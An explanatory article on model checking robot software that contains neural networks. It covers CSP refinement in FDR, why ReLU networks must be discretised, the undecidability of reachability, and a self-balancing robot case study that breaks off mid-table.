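# Model checking robot controllers that contain neural networks: why the networks are discretised and what the result proves

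## Robot controllers, neural networks and refinement checking

Model checking is a method for proving that a design has a given property. Engineers write a precise model of the design, state the property, and run a model checker, a program that decides automatically whether the model has it, usually by exploring every situation the model can reach. The method has become more relevant to robotics as software takes over jobs that hardware used to do. *Safety assurance of an industrial robotic control system using hardware/software co-verification* (2021) describes industrial robots whose safety functions are moving from relays and interlock circuits into code, and examines the high-voltage control system of an ABB paint robot.

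Some robot software now contains a neural network, a mathematical function whose numerical settings come from training on data and not from a programmer. These settings and the values that pass through the network are real numbers, so a checker that works through situations one at a time cannot cover them all. One way round this is to check a discretised network, a substitute whose numbers all come from a small finite set, although it is less obvious what the result proves about the original network.

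### A robot that balances on two wheels

Baxter and Cavalcanti's *RoboStar demonstrator* models the software of a small hobby robot that stands on two wheels, like a Segway, and whose motors must keep correcting its balance to stop it falling over. An accelerometer and a gyroscope measure how far the robot leans and how fast the lean is changing, and magnetic sensors measure wheel speed. Every 5 milliseconds, a timer starts a function that reads the sensors, calculates a correction and sets the two motors.

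The correction has three parts. The software recomputes the part that counters the lean on every cycle, the part that counters unwanted speed every 50 milliseconds, and the part that counters unwanted turning every 25 milliseconds. It sends the right motor the sum of all three. For the left motor, it subtracts the turning part instead of adding it, so this part drives the wheels in opposite directions and straightens the robot. If the robot leans more than 30 degrees, the software stops both motors.

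The part that counters the lean is the one that matters here. It takes two inputs, the angle error *e* (how far the robot is from upright) and the rate of change *d* of that error, and computes

output = P × e + D × d

where P and D are constants that an engineer tunes. Control engineers call this a proportional-derivative controller.

Attala (2023), in *Verification of RoboChart Models with Neural Network Components*, replaces this controller with a neural network. The controller only does two multiplications and an addition, so it doesn't need a network, but a small example makes it easier to see how a network fits into a larger program. Networks have clearer practical benefits in other systems. Attala recounts that in a collision avoidance system for aircraft, a network replaced a large look-up table. The network ran faster and cut storage by a factor of 1000, because the aircraft had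 to store only the network's settings. Networks are also useful for tasks that have no formula. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (2018) considers a robot whose network turns laser-scanner images into control commands. Designers often train this kind of network to imitate an expert driver.

However, the network's behaviour depends heavily on its training data, and an engineer cannot work out that behaviour from the code as one can with the formula P × e + D × d.

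### Weights, biases and ReLU

A neural network consists of nodes arranged in layers. In the simplest kind, and the only kind needed here, every node receives the outputs of all the nodes in the layer before it. The node multiplies each of these inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products, adds one more number called a bias, and applies an activation function to the total. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

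ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A whole layer with inputs **x** computes ReLU(W**x** + **b**), where the matrix W holds the weights and the vector **b** holds the biases. Training adjusts the weights and biases step by step until the network's outputs come close to the desired outputs on a set of examples. The weights and biases then stay fixed.

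Attala's network for the balancing robot has two inputs, one node in a middle ("hidden") layer and one output node. That makes three weights and two biases, and it is small enough to work through by hand. The inputs need scaling first: Attala, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Algebraic Semantics for Verifying Intelligent Robotic Control Software*, assumed for this controller that all values lie between 0 and 1. Take a scaled error of 0.5 and a scaled rate of change of 0.2. The hidden node has weights 1.22838 and 0.132874 and bias 0.125424, so it computes

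max(0, 1.22838 × 0.5 + 0.132874 × 0.2 + 0.125424) = 0.7662

The output node has weight 0.744636 and bias −0.107753:

max(0, 0.744636 × 0.7662 − 0.107753) = 0.4628

Here neither ReLU changes its input. But when both inputs to the network are 0, the hidden node outputs its bias, 0.125424, and the total at the output node is −0.0144, which the ReLU changes to 0.

When none of the ReLUs clips its value, the two steps multiply out to a single expression, 0.9147e + 0.0989d − 0.0144. Apart from the small offset, this has the same form as the engineer's formula, so training has produced roughly a proportional-derivative controller. Larger networks do not simplify like this. Attala also tested verification tools on a network based on a real robot's controller, with two inputs, one output and two hidden layers of 32 nodes each. It has 1,185 weights and biases, and whether each ReLU clips its value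 depends on the input.

### Processes that communicate by events

To prove something about the whole program, an engineer needs a language that describes the network and the rest of the software in the same terms. CSP, short for Communicating Sequential Processes, is one. It describes a system as a set of processes that interact through events. An event is a single communication, including the value it carries, and it happens in an instant: all the processes that share it take part at once. Here is a very crude balancing controller in the form of CSP that tools can read:

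```
channel angle, motor : {-1, 0, 1}
READ = angle?x -> DRIVE(x)
DRIVE(x) = motor!x -> READ
```

The first line declares two channels, each of which can carry only three values. On `angle` they stand for leaning back, upright and leaning forward, and on `motor` they stand for the matching motor settings. In the second line, `angle?x` accepts any value on the channel `angle` and names it x, and the arrow means "and then". In the third, `motor!x` sends that value to the motor, and the process starts again. The event `angle.1` means that the value 1 passes along the channel `angle`, and `motor.1` means the same for `motor`. One possible history is: `angle.1`, `motor.1`, `angle.0`, `motor.0`.

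Larger models combine processes in parallel, and these processes synchronise on the events they share. A modeller can also hide events, which turns them into internal steps that no outside process can observe or block. In a CSP model of a neural network, for instance, the events that pass values from one layer to the next are hidden, so only the inputs and the final output are visible.

A handful of terms describe what a process can do.

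A *trace* of a process is a finite sequence of visible events that the process can perform from its start. The history above is a trace of `READ`, and so is every prefix of it, including the empty sequence.

A *refusal* is a set of events that the process can decline when it has no internal steps left. After `angle.1`, the controller refuses every event except `motor.1`. Traces record only which events may happen, so specifying that an event must be possible requires refusals.

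*Deadlock* is the state in which a process refuses every event. CSP has a process that does nothing else, `STOP`.

*Divergence* is an endless run of internal steps with no visible event, so from outside the program appears to have hung.

A process is *deterministic* if it never diverges and, after any trace, cannot both accept and refuse the same event. `READ` is deterministic because the sensor value determines what comes next.

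### Refinement, with a pass and a fail

The central question in CSP is whether one process can safely replace another. The specification is the process that defines the allowed behaviour, and the implementation is the process under test. In *FDR3*, Gibson-Robinson, Armstrong and colleagues define an implementation as refining a specification if every behaviour of the implementation is also a behaviour of the specification. In the simplest version, the behaviours are traces. A stricter version also compares refusals after each trace, and the strictest adds divergences.

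Suppose the specification is a little more permissive than the controller above. After a sensor reading, it allows the software either to drive the motor at the matching setting or to leave it at rest:

```
SPEC  = angle?x -> (motor!x -> SPEC |~| motor!0 -> SPEC)
FLIP  = angle?x -> motor!(-x) -> FLIP
STALL = angle?x -> STOP
```

The symbol `|~|` stands for an internal choice, which the process makes and its environment cannot influence. This makes `SPEC` nondeterministic, so after `angle.1` it may accept or refuse `motor.1`.

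The controller `READ` refines `SPEC` because it always takes the first option, and a refinement may drop options that the specification leaves open. `FLIP` has a sign error and does not refine `SPEC`. It allows the trace `angle.1`, `motor.-1`, which `SPEC` does not. On a real robot, this trace would drive the wheels the wrong way and tip the robot over.

`STALL` reads the sensor once and then stops for good. Its only traces are the empty one and those with a single sensor reading. `SPEC` has all of these, so `STALL` passes a check on traces alone. It fails a check that also compares refusals, because after `angle.1` the specification may refuse either `motor.0` or `motor.1` but never both together, and `STALL` refuses both. A controller that does nothing satisfies any specification that only forbids behaviour, so a pass means little unless the reader knows which version of refinement was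 checked.

Refinement also compares values exactly. If the specification requires an output of 0.47 and the implementation sends 0.46, the check fails, however harmless the difference. This is usually desirable for a hand-written controller but awkward for a trained network, which only approximates its target.

### From diagrams to a verdict: RoboChart and FDR

Few roboticists write CSP by hand, but many draw state machines, diagrams in which boxes stand for the stages of a program and arrows for the moves between them. These drawings often have no precise meaning. Miyazawa, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) designed RoboChart, a diagram language that looks much like them but has a definition in CSP. A RoboChart model of a robot's software, called a module, contains a robotic platform and one or more controllers. The platform represents the hardware only through the services it offers. For the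 balancing robot, these include an event `angle` that delivers the current tilt and an operation that sets the speed of the left motor. Each controller contains one or more state machines, which specify how the software uses those services.

An accompanying program, RoboTool, translates the diagrams into CSP automatically. According to *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026), engineers can write the properties they want to check in a restricted form of English, and RoboTool translates these into CSP too, runs the model checker and produces a report. In *Modelling and Verifying Robotic Software that uses Neural Networks*, Attala, Cavalcanti and Woodcock added to the language a kind of controller whose behaviour comes from a network's weights and biases. In the balancing robot, this controller has the same two input events and output event as the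 state machine it replaces, so the rest of the diagram does not need to change.

The model checker is FDR, short for Failures Divergence Refinement. A "failure" is a trace together with a refusal. FDR checks an implementation against a specification in stages.

First it turns each process into a graph. The nodes are the states the process can be in, and each arrow is labelled with the event that leads from one state to another. The graph of `READ` has four states: one where it waits for the sensor, and one for each of the three values it might be about to send.

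Next, FDR rewrites the specification's graph so that it has no internal steps and each trace leads to exactly one state. This can take a lot of computation, but specifications tend to be small.

Then FDR explores the two graphs together. It keeps a list of pairs, each with a specification state and an implementation state that the same trace can reach, beginning with the two starting states. For each pair, it checks that the specification allows whatever the implementation can refuse. It then looks in the specification's graph for each event the implementation can perform next. If the event is there, the two resulting states form a new pair; otherwise, FDR has found a violation. An internal step changes only the implementation state.

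With `SPEC` and `READ`, the search reaches four pairs and then only repeats them, so it stops and the check passes. The result covers runs of any length, because a longer run can only revisit the same states. With `FLIP`, the search fails at the second event, and FDR returns the trace `angle.1` then `motor.-1` (or its mirror image) as a counterexample. The search finishes all traces of one length before it starts on longer ones, so no shorter counterexample exists, which makes the bug easier to find.

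Many other questions can be expressed as refinement checks, and FDR converts checks for deadlock and determinism into this form. In *The challenges and triumphs of CSP–based formal verification*, Roscoe and Antonino (2024) encode noughts and crosses in a page of CSP and use two refinement checks to show that neither player can force a win.

The search is fast. Gibson-Robinson and colleagues report up to 7 billion states an hour on 16 processor cores, and Cocotec also says, on its page for the newer version FDR4, that the tool can handle billions of states. But the graphs have to be finite, and a model can quickly exceed even that capacity. When Roscoe tried to model a blockchain in detail, he could never include anything close to a realistic number of blocks, participants and keys.

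### Enumerating states and solving formulas

FDR, like some other checkers, lists the states and visits them. Others write the question as a formula and pass it to a solver, a program that searches for values that make the formula true. The difference matters for neural networks because a solver can work with real numbers directly.

For example, suppose an engineer wants to check that the balancing robot's network never outputs more than 1 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. There are infinitely many such inputs, so no program can try them all. Instead, the engineer writes down the equations of the two nodes, adds the limits on the inputs and the opposite of the desired property (output greater than 1), and asks a solver for a solution. Any solution is a counterexample, and if the solver shows that none exists, the property holds for every input in the range. The expression worked out earlier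 confirms that there is no solution in this case, because the largest possible output is 0.9147 + 0.0989 − 0.0144, or just over 0.999.

ReLUs make these networks hard to verify. Each ReLU either passes its value on or clips it to zero, and once that is fixed for all of them, the network is a linear formula that standard methods handle well. But *n* ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, and much of the work in this field aims to avoid checking most of them. The method in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, for example, uses two solvers. One proposes which ReLUs are active without using the weights, and the other checks whether any real input could produce that pattern given the weights, the robot's motion and its laser scanner.

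Still, the problem is NP-complete even for simple properties, and running times vary a great deal. Attala tried a range of tools on one property of an aircraft collision avoidance network, with a two-hour limit. Only two settled it, both solvers built for ReLU networks. Marabou took 131 seconds on average, and its predecessor, Reluplex, took 1,349.

The two families overlap. In *Recent Developments in FDR*, Armstrong, Goldsmith and colleagues report adding bounded model checking to FDR, a technique that typically encodes all runs up to a fixed length as a formula for a solver. The checks on discretised networks, however, use FDR's ordinary search through states.

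### Properties of the network and properties of the software

Attala, Cavalcanti and Woodcock distinguish component-level properties, which concern the network alone, from module-level properties, which concern the entire control software and may depend on every part of it. "The output never exceeds 1" is a component-level property. Another is the property that image recognition researchers study most, that a tiny change to a picture should not change its label.

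One property of the balancing robot's software is that both motors get the value 0 whenever the tilt exceeds the limit. This doesn't depend on the network's output, because the surrounding state machine is supposed to override it. Another property is that both motors always get the same value when the speed and turning corrections are switched off. This depends on the network, the code that adds up the corrections, and the order in which the parts exchange their results. Even if a network meets every requirement its designers set for it, the surrounding program can still wait forever for an output or feed the network data from the wrong sensor. A check on the order of events found a mistake of this kind in the model of the balancing robot, where two sensor connections were swapped.

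Solvers such as Marabou cannot find a fault of that kind, because their input formulas describe a network and contain no events, refusals or deadlocks. FDR can find one, but Attala and colleagues (2025) note that it cannot handle real numbers, which the original network uses.

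## Theory: why the checker needs finitely many values

CSP allows real numbers, so an engineer can define the original network, including its weights, as a set of processes. Real numbers become a problem when FDR turns those processes into graphs.

### A network as a set of processes

Attala published an encoding of networks in CSP in 2023, and Attala and colleagues revised it in 2025. The revised version uses two channels. `layerRes` carries the results of nodes, so `layerRes.1.1.v` means that node 1 of layer 1 has produced the value v. Layer 0 stands for the network's inputs. `nodeOut` carries weighted inputs inside a node, so `nodeOut.1.1.2.v` means that v is the second weighted input of node 1 in layer 1. In slightly simplified notation, a node with m inputs looks like this:

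```
Edge(l,n,i) = layerRes.(l-1).i?x -> nodeOut.l.n.i!(x * weight(l,n,i)) -> SKIP

Collator(l,n,0,sum) = layerRes.l.n!relu(sum + bias(l,n)) -> SKIP
Collator(l,n,r,sum) = nodeOut.l.n.(m-r+1)?x -> Collator(l,n,r-1,sum+x)

Node(l,n) = ((Edge(l,n,1) ; ... ; Edge(l,n,m))
             [| nodeOut.l.n |] Collator(l,n,m,0)) \ nodeOut.l.n
```

For each incoming connection, an `Edge` process reads a value from the previous layer, multiplies it by the weight and passes on the product. `SKIP` ends a process successfully and the semicolon then starts the next one, so the node works through its inputs in order. The `Collator` keeps a running total, and r counts the products still to come. When r reaches 0, the `Collator` adds the bias, applies ReLU and sends the result. The last definition runs the edges and the collator in parallel, makes them synchronise on `nodeOut`, and hides that channel from outside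 the node.

The nodes in a layer run in parallel and all synchronise on the results of the previous layer, so a single event delivers a value to every node in the layer. The layers also run in parallel, and the output events of one are the input events of the next. Once the output layer has finished, the network starts again.

For the balancing robot's network, with the inputs 0.5 and 0.2 from the earlier example, one cycle consists of seven events:

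| Channel | Value | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| `layerRes.0.1` | 0.5 | angle error |
| `nodeOut.1.1.1` | 0.6142 | 1.22838 × 0.5 |
| `layerRes.0.2` | 0.2 | rate of change |
| `nodeOut.1.1.2` | 0.0266 | 0.132874 × 0.2 |
| `layerRes.1.1` | 0.7662 | both products plus the bias, after ReLU |
| `nodeOut.2.1.1` | 0.5705 | 0.744636 × 0.7662 |
| `layerRes.2.1` | 0.4628 | product plus the bias, after ReLU |

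The 2023 definitions contain an error in the first step, where an edge into node n has `layerRes.(l-1).n` where it should have `layerRes.(l-1).i`, so it uses the node's number instead of the input's. As written, every edge into the hidden node would receive the same input, and the node would never accept the other one. Attala's worked trace shows the intended behaviour, and the 2025 version has the right index.

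One more process, the interpreter, connects the network to the rest of the software. It accepts the inputs in any order, scales them to the network's range and passes them on, then scales the output back. The hidden node always reads the angle error first, so the interpreter has to store the rate of change if that arrives earlier.

### One branch for every value

An edge begins with the input `?x`. FDR expands this input into a list of values, whereas a human reader can take `x` to be any number. In an example from Gibson-Robinson and colleagues, `c?x -> STOP` becomes a choice between `c.0 -> STOP` and `c.1 -> STOP` when the channel carries only 0 and 1. The list comes from the channel's declaration, according to Cocotec's *Defining Processes*, a page of the FDR4 manual.

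If the declaration allowed every real number between 0 and 1, the expansion would never end. The graph would also be infinite, because the edge must store x from when it reads it until it sends the product, so each value of x needs its own state.

According to the manual for the older FDR2, from the University of Oxford, a model may declare an infinite channel as long as it uses only a finite part of it. For example, a process can use a channel of integers if it only ever sends 3. An edge, however, has to accept any value that arrives, so it uses the whole channel.

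FDR's input language has no real numbers. Hackage's *CSPM.DataStructures.Literals*, which documents the parser library behind FDR3, lists the constants a model can contain: integers of finite size, truth values, characters and strings. FDR2 once had experimental support for floating-point numbers, the usual computer approximation of real numbers. Its University of Oxford manual lists them as unsupported and says that `3.1` means the pair of integers 3 and 1. A modeller who wants fractions has to count in small units, for example writing 0.75 as 75, with a hundredth as the unit.

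A program is data independent if it copies values but never calculates with them. Checking such a program with a few sample values can be enough to cover all possible values. Roscoe and Antonino mention data independence as a way to prove some results about unbounded types such as the integers, though they count that kind of proof among the great challenges for CSP. Parts of a robot's software may be data independent, but a neural network is not, because it does arithmetic on every value it receives.

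### Counting events and states

Suppose each signal can take k different values. How large does the model of the balancing robot's network become?

Each `layerRes` event has a layer number from 0 to 2, a node number and one of k values. With two inputs, the node numbers must run from 1 to 2, which gives 3 × 2 × k = 6k events. For `nodeOut` there are two layers, two node numbers, two input numbers and k values, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × k = 8k events. The two channels together have 14k events.

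Only half of these events can ever happen. The network has a single hidden node and a single output node, so an event such as `layerRes.2.2.v` refers to a node that does not exist. FDR's channel declarations must combine every layer number with every node number, so the largest layer sets the node range for every layer. The waste grows with the network. With ten inputs and the same two nodes, the network would use only 23k of the 230k declared events.

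The number of states grows exponentially with the number of inputs. While the inputs are arriving, each is either missing or present with one of k values, so it has k + 1 possible states. Two inputs that can arrive in either order give (k + 1)² combinations, and ten give (k + 1)¹⁰. These figures cover only the interpreter as it waits for its inputs, and leave out the arithmetic and the rest of the robot's software.

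| Values per signal (k) | Events declared, two inputs | Input states, two inputs | Input states, ten inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42 | 16 | 1,048,576 |
| 256 (8-bit integers) | 3,584 | 66,049 | about 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| about 4.3 billion (32-bit floats) | about 60 billion | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | about 2.1 × 10⁹⁶ |

We can judge which of these are feasible by comparing them with what FDR has done. The largest run that Gibson-Robinson and colleagues report checked a puzzle with 19.8 billion states and 67.3 billion transitions. It took a 16-core server about 7 hours and 17 minutes and used 298.5 GB of storage, more than twice the machine's memory. The other model checkers they tried on the puzzle ran out of space.

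At FDR's best reported speed of 7 billion states an hour, one server would take about 300,000 years to check the 32-bit case with two inputs and about 20 billion years to check the 8-bit case with ten. Cocotec advertises a cluster version of FDR4 whose speed rises in proportion to the number of machines, but a thousand servers would still take about 300 years to check the 32-bit case.

32-bit floats meet the theoretical requirement because there are finitely many of them, but they are useless in practice. With only two inputs, each input can still take many values. 256 values each produce only 66,049 input states, and even 16-bit values produce about 4.3 billion, fewer than in the puzzle. With ten inputs, ten values each already produce about 25.9 billion, more than in the puzzle.

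The number of events also matters, even before the search begins. For processes in parallel, FDR builds a list of rules for combining their events, with at least one rule for each event a process can perform. A network that uses 32-bit floats would need tens of billions of rules.

Wide layers also increase the number of states, independently of k. The first hidden layer of Attala's larger test network has 32 nodes. Each input event reaches all 32 at once, and the nodes then pass on their own multiplications in any order. Since each node may or may not have taken this step, a single input value can lead to 2³², or about 4.3 billion, combinations. The University of Oxford's *FDR Manual* (2020) describes compression functions that reduce a process to a smaller one with equivalent behaviour. A modeller can avoid this growth by applying them to each node separately, which removes these internal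 steps before the nodes run together. But a compressed node still has to distinguish inputs that lead to different results.

The specification needs finite values as well. If it is the conventional controller, it reads the same two inputs and must compute P × e + D × d within the same set of numbers, so its graph also grows with k. FDR has to rewrite this graph before the search. Roscoe and Antonino point out that checking refinement is PSPACE-hard in the number of states in the specification, which means it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input. This is a reason to keep k small when the specification is a numerical controller.

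### Why the weights need discretising too

The weights add no states because they are constants, so discretising only the signals might seem enough.

An edge multiplies a signal x by a weight w and sends the product on the channel `nodeOut`, which can carry only the values in its declaration. The product may not be one of those values. Suppose signals can be 0, 0.5 or 1, and the weight is 1.22838. The products are 0, 0.61419 and 1.22838, and the last two are not in the declared set.

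Adding the missing numbers to the set doesn't help. Attala's encoding has one type, called `Value`, for everything that passes through the network. If 1.22838 is added, the edge must also accept it as an input, and the product is about 1.50892, which must be added too, and so on forever. The same happens with any weight w other than −1, 0 and 1, because the numbers x, wx, w²x and so on are all different when x is not zero.

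Even with those three weights, the collator can produce sums outside the set. A finite set that contains any number besides 0 is not closed under addition, meaning that some sums of its members are not in the set. For example, if the largest number in the set is positive, adding it to itself gives a number outside the set. Adding a bias can also give a number outside the set.

In principle, the modeller could keep the weights exact by giving each channel its own set of values, worked out in advance from the inputs. If both inputs come in tenths from 0 to 1, they have 11 values each, so the hidden node and the output node can each produce at most 121 results, and every set is finite without rounding. But a node with m such inputs can have up to 11ᵐ different results, and the numbers get long. In the example above, the hidden node's exact result is 0.7661888, or 7,661,888 ten-millionths, and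 the output weight is 744,636 millionths. Multiplying these two whole numbers gives about 5.7 trillion, but FDR2's 32-bit integers only go up to about 2.1 billion.

Rounding the weights as well as the signals avoids both problems. Both are rounded in the case study of the balancing robot, where the weights are very coarse.

### When a sum falls outside the set

Suppose the signals can be −1, 0 or 1, and a node has two inputs, each with weight 1, and a bias of 0. If both inputs are 1, the total is 2. The collator should then send `layerRes.1.1.2`, but the model has no such event. Without a rule for this case, the definition is incomplete and checking it is meaningless.

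One possible rule is saturation, which replaces any number outside the range with the nearest end of the range, so the total of 2 becomes 1. The model is now complete, but the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) lead to the same output, so the check can no longer detect a fault that depends on the difference between them.

Saturation can also change the property that a check establishes. For example, a tutorial in the University of Oxford's FDR4 manual models a tennis match between players A and B and checks whether A can ever get two games ahead. The specification has to record how many games A is behind, a number with no upper limit. To keep the specification finite, the tutorial stops counting at six and permits any result from then on. The check therefore proves the weaker property that A cannot get two games ahead *if A has never been six games behind*, as the tutorial states. A neural network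 model with a saturating sum has similar built-in conditions, which are easy to forget to write down.

Rounding moves a number that lies between two members of the set to the nearest one. The result can depend on when the rounding happens. Suppose both weights are 0.4 and both inputs are 1. The exact total is 0.8, which rounds to 1. But the CSP encoding sends the products separately on `nodeOut`, so each has to be in the set before the collator adds them. Each 0.4 rounds to 0, and the total is 0. A modeller can reduce this effect by giving `nodeOut` a finer set of values than `layerRes`, but this adds more events.

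The order of the additions can also matter. If a node receives 1, 1 and −1 and saturates after each step, the running total goes 1, 1, 0. With the order 1, −1, 1 it goes 1, 0, 1. The collator in the 2025 encoding always adds the products in the same order, so the same inputs always give the same result. Because its running total is not an event, the modeller may also let the total leave the set temporarily and saturate only at the end, in which case both orders give 1.

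Whole-number division also introduces errors. When the divisor is positive, FDR2 rounds every quotient down, even a negative one. To convert −144 ten-thousandths into hundredths, a modeller would divide by 100 and get −2, although −1.44 is closer to −1. Repeating this in every node pushes all the results slightly downwards. Adding 50 before dividing fixes this, since −94 divided by 100 gives −1.

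Numbers too large for FDR's integers are a worse problem because their effect is undefined. According to the FDR2 manual, the program may report an error, or the number may silently wrap around. If it wraps, a large positive total could become negative, and the model would drive the wheels backwards where the real controller drives them forwards. The check might then report a nonexistent fault or miss a real one. Applying an explicit saturation rule before the numbers get that large prevents this.

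### Questions that no program can always answer

So far the case for finite values has rested on how FDR works. But some questions about real-valued networks are undecidable, which means that no program, whether or not it works like FDR, can answer them correctly every time.

The standard example is reachability, the problem of deciding whether a system that starts in one given set of states can ever get into another. For a balancing robot, the target set might be all the states in which it has fallen over. When the network runs only once, the problem is decidable, though NP-complete. It becomes much harder when the network's output affects its next input, as on a real robot, where the motor setting changes the angle the sensors measure next.

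Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2021), in *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments*, proved that reachability is undecidable for a ReLU network that repeatedly observes an environment and acts on it, when the states are real numbers and the number of steps is unlimited. Their proof builds a system that simulates a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. No program can decide, for every Turing machine, whether it will halt.

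The tape is stored in the digits of two real numbers, one for the part to the left of the machine's head and one for the part to the right. The tape symbols are 0, 1 and 2. Suppose the right part is 0.121, representing the symbols 1, 2, 1, and the left part is 0.1. The machine writes a 2 in the current cell and moves right. Multiplying 0.121 by 10 gives 1.21. The whole part, 1, is the symbol now under the head, and the remaining 0.21 is the new right part. The new left part is (2 + 0.1) / 10 = 0.21.

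Each such move needs only multiplication by constants and addition, apart from reading off the whole part, which a small ReLU network can do. The system reaches its target exactly when the Turing machine halts. A program that could always decide reachability could therefore also decide halting, which is impossible.

The proof works whether the network or the environment simulates the machine. In one version, the environment simulates it and the network always outputs the same number. In the other, the network does the whole simulation and the environment only stores the network's output.

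In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) reached the same conclusion with a very simple system. The plant, which is the physical system being controlled, just passes the network's output back as the network's next input. The network has three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and only whole-number weights, and the system has a single starting state.

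This network imitates a two-counter machine, which can do just four things: add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from a counter, jump to another line of its program if a counter is 0, and stop. The three signals hold the current line number and the two counters. For each line of the program except the last, which stops the machine, the network contains a group of nodes that carries out the instruction if the line number matches and otherwise leaves the signals alone. A few ReLUs are enough to test for a match. With whole numbers, for instance,

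ReLU(1 − ReLU(p − q) − ReLU(q − p))

is 1 if p equals q and 0 if it doesn't. All the groups work at once, and the last layer subtracts the surplus copies of the signals. Halting is undecidable for these machines as well. Schilling and Zimmermann also show that one hidden layer is enough, if it is wide and the number of inputs and outputs can grow with the machine's program.

The Turing machine proof keeps all signals within a small range but needs unlimited decimal places to store the tape. The counter proof uses only whole numbers, but the counters can grow without limit. A discretised network therefore has to limit both the precision of its signals, by rounding, and their size, by saturation. Rounding every signal to a whole number would still leave reachability undecidable if the numbers could be arbitrarily large.

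If each of m signals can take k values, the system has at most kᵐ states. If it can reach a target, it can do so in fewer than kᵐ steps, because the shortest route never visits a state twice. A search can therefore always finish in principle, but the figures for ten inputs show that it may be impractical.

### Bounded questions about real-valued systems

Another way to regain decidability is to keep the real numbers and limit the number of time steps. Akintunde and colleagues define a language for properties that refer to a fixed number of steps, such as "whatever the environment does, the robot stays upright for the next 20 steps". They prove that checking these properties is decidable if the environment's behaviour is piecewise linear, like that of a ReLU network, and allows a limited number of outcomes at each step.

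The problem is PSPACE-hard, and the best upper bound they give is the complexity class coNEXPTIME. For a problem in this class, a program given the right evidence can confirm a violation in exponential time, but finding that evidence may take far longer.

The method turns the question into linear constraints over real and integer variables, and looks for a solution that violates the property. If the environment has b possible outcomes at each step, a condition on every possible future needs b copies of the constraints for the first step, b² for the second, and so on. With three outcomes and ten steps, the last step needs 59,049 copies. Plain safety properties avoid this growth. A single future in which the robot falls refutes "the robot always stays upright", and the constraints for one future grow only polynomially with the number of steps.

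Schilling and Zimmermann give a partial result for unlimited time. Reachability is semi-decidable if automata over infinite words can describe the plant and the sets of starting and target states. Such automata can represent real numbers as infinite strings of binary digits, and they can describe plants that include some models of adaptive cruise control. A program can examine all the states reachable in one step, then two, then three, and so on. If the system can reach the target, the program will eventually detect this. If it can't, the program may run forever, so a week without an answer doesn't show whether the robot is safe.

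### Checkers that do not need finite values

Checkers that enumerate states, such as FDR, need a finite set of values, but solvers do not. The method of Akintunde and colleagues, for example, accepts real-valued signals and the original weights. Attala and colleagues (2025) combined the solver Marabou with the proof assistant Isabelle to keep the real numbers.

Simulation doesn't need a finite set either. Attala also wrote the 2023 encoding in Java, with the same division into edges, collators and layers, and ran it on double-precision floating-point numbers. A simulation follows one set of inputs at a time, so it doesn't have to list the others and provides no evidence about them.

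## Case study: a self-balancing robot checked with a discretised network

Attala's Java simulation was one of two early tests of the CSP encoding. The other used FDR, so it needed a discretised network. The robot is the two-wheeled balancer described earlier, and its network is small enough for a reader to redo every calculation by hand.

### Making room for the network

FDR had trouble handling numbers even before the model included a neural network. Baxter and Cavalcanti made four versions of the robot's RoboChart model. The first avoided repetition by using one general function for all three corrections. The function described a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, which adds a term for the accumulated error to the proportional-derivative formula. It relied heavily on structured data types, which made checking the model with FDR infeasible. In the second version, each correction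 had its own operation, as in the robot's C++ code, but the check ran into a division by zero caused by the way RoboChart's translation into CSP handled parameters. The third version avoided the division, and the fourth corrected the swapped sensor connections.

In these models, one main state machine does everything in sequence. It reads the tilt, calls the operation that computes the correction for the lean, and waits for the result. A network could replace that operation, and Attala defined a RoboChart component for this purpose. The case study instead uses the network controller introduced earlier, which runs in parallel with the rest of the software. Attala considers the parallel controller more useful for large networks, which take longer to compute, and for networks that communicate with each other.

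The parallel component could only replace an angle controller that was separate from the other operations, so Attala rewrote the robot's model and turned the three operations into state machines that communicate by events. The main state machine sends the angle error and its rate of change to the angle controller, then waits for the correction before starting any speed or turning calculation due in that cycle. Three true-or-false variables record whether a calculation is still running, and a fourth records whether the angle correction has already arrived. Without the fourth, the software could request the same correction twice in one cycle.

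RoboStar, the York group that developed RoboChart, notes on its page about the robot that each calculation can still run only in its assigned cycles. Attala reports that the rewritten model and the sequential one refine each other, so they behave the same at the sensors and motors.

The angle controller has two states. In the first it reads the error e and the rate of change d. In the second it computes P × e + D × d, sends the result and returns to the first state. It keeps no data from one cycle to the next, which is essential because the network that replaces it has no memory. A network of this kind could not replace a controller with an integral term, which needs past errors.

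### The numbers in the discretised network

A five-line text file describes the trained network. It contains the name of the activation function, the hidden node's two weights and bias, and the output node's weight and bias. For model checking, Attala replaced the weights and biases with much simpler numbers. In the thesis's illustration, all three weights are 1 and both biases are 0.

The hidden node then computes max(0, e + d). The output node multiplies this by 1, adds 0 and applies ReLU, which changes nothing because the value is never negative. The whole network therefore computes

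output = max(0, e + d)

The discretised network sets all three weights to 1. Rounding the trained weights, which are about 1.23, 0.13 and 0.74, to the nearest whole number would instead give 1, 0 and 1, and the network would then compute max(0, e) and ignore the rate of change. Setting all the weights to 1 keeps both inputs in use but gives them equal influence, whereas in the trained network the rate of change has only about a ninth of the influence of the angle error.

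The difference is easy to see when each input is either 0 or 1:

| Error e | Rate of change d | Trained network | Trained numbers, rounded | All weights 1, all biases 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.900 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.085 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.999 | 1 | 2 |

The rounded network matches the trained network to the nearest whole number in all four rows, while the network in the illustration does so in only two.

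### One cycle, event by event

Attala traces one cycle of the discretised network for an error of 1 and a rate of change of 0. The last number in each event is the value the event carries.

| Event | What it does |
|---|---|
| `layerRes.0.1.1` | delivers the error, 1, to the hidden node |
| `layerRes.0.2.0` | delivers the rate of change, 0, to the hidden node |
| `nodeOut.1.1.1.1` | passes on the first product, 1 × 1 = 1 |
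| `nodeOut.1.1.2.0` | passes on the second product, 1 × 0 = 0 |
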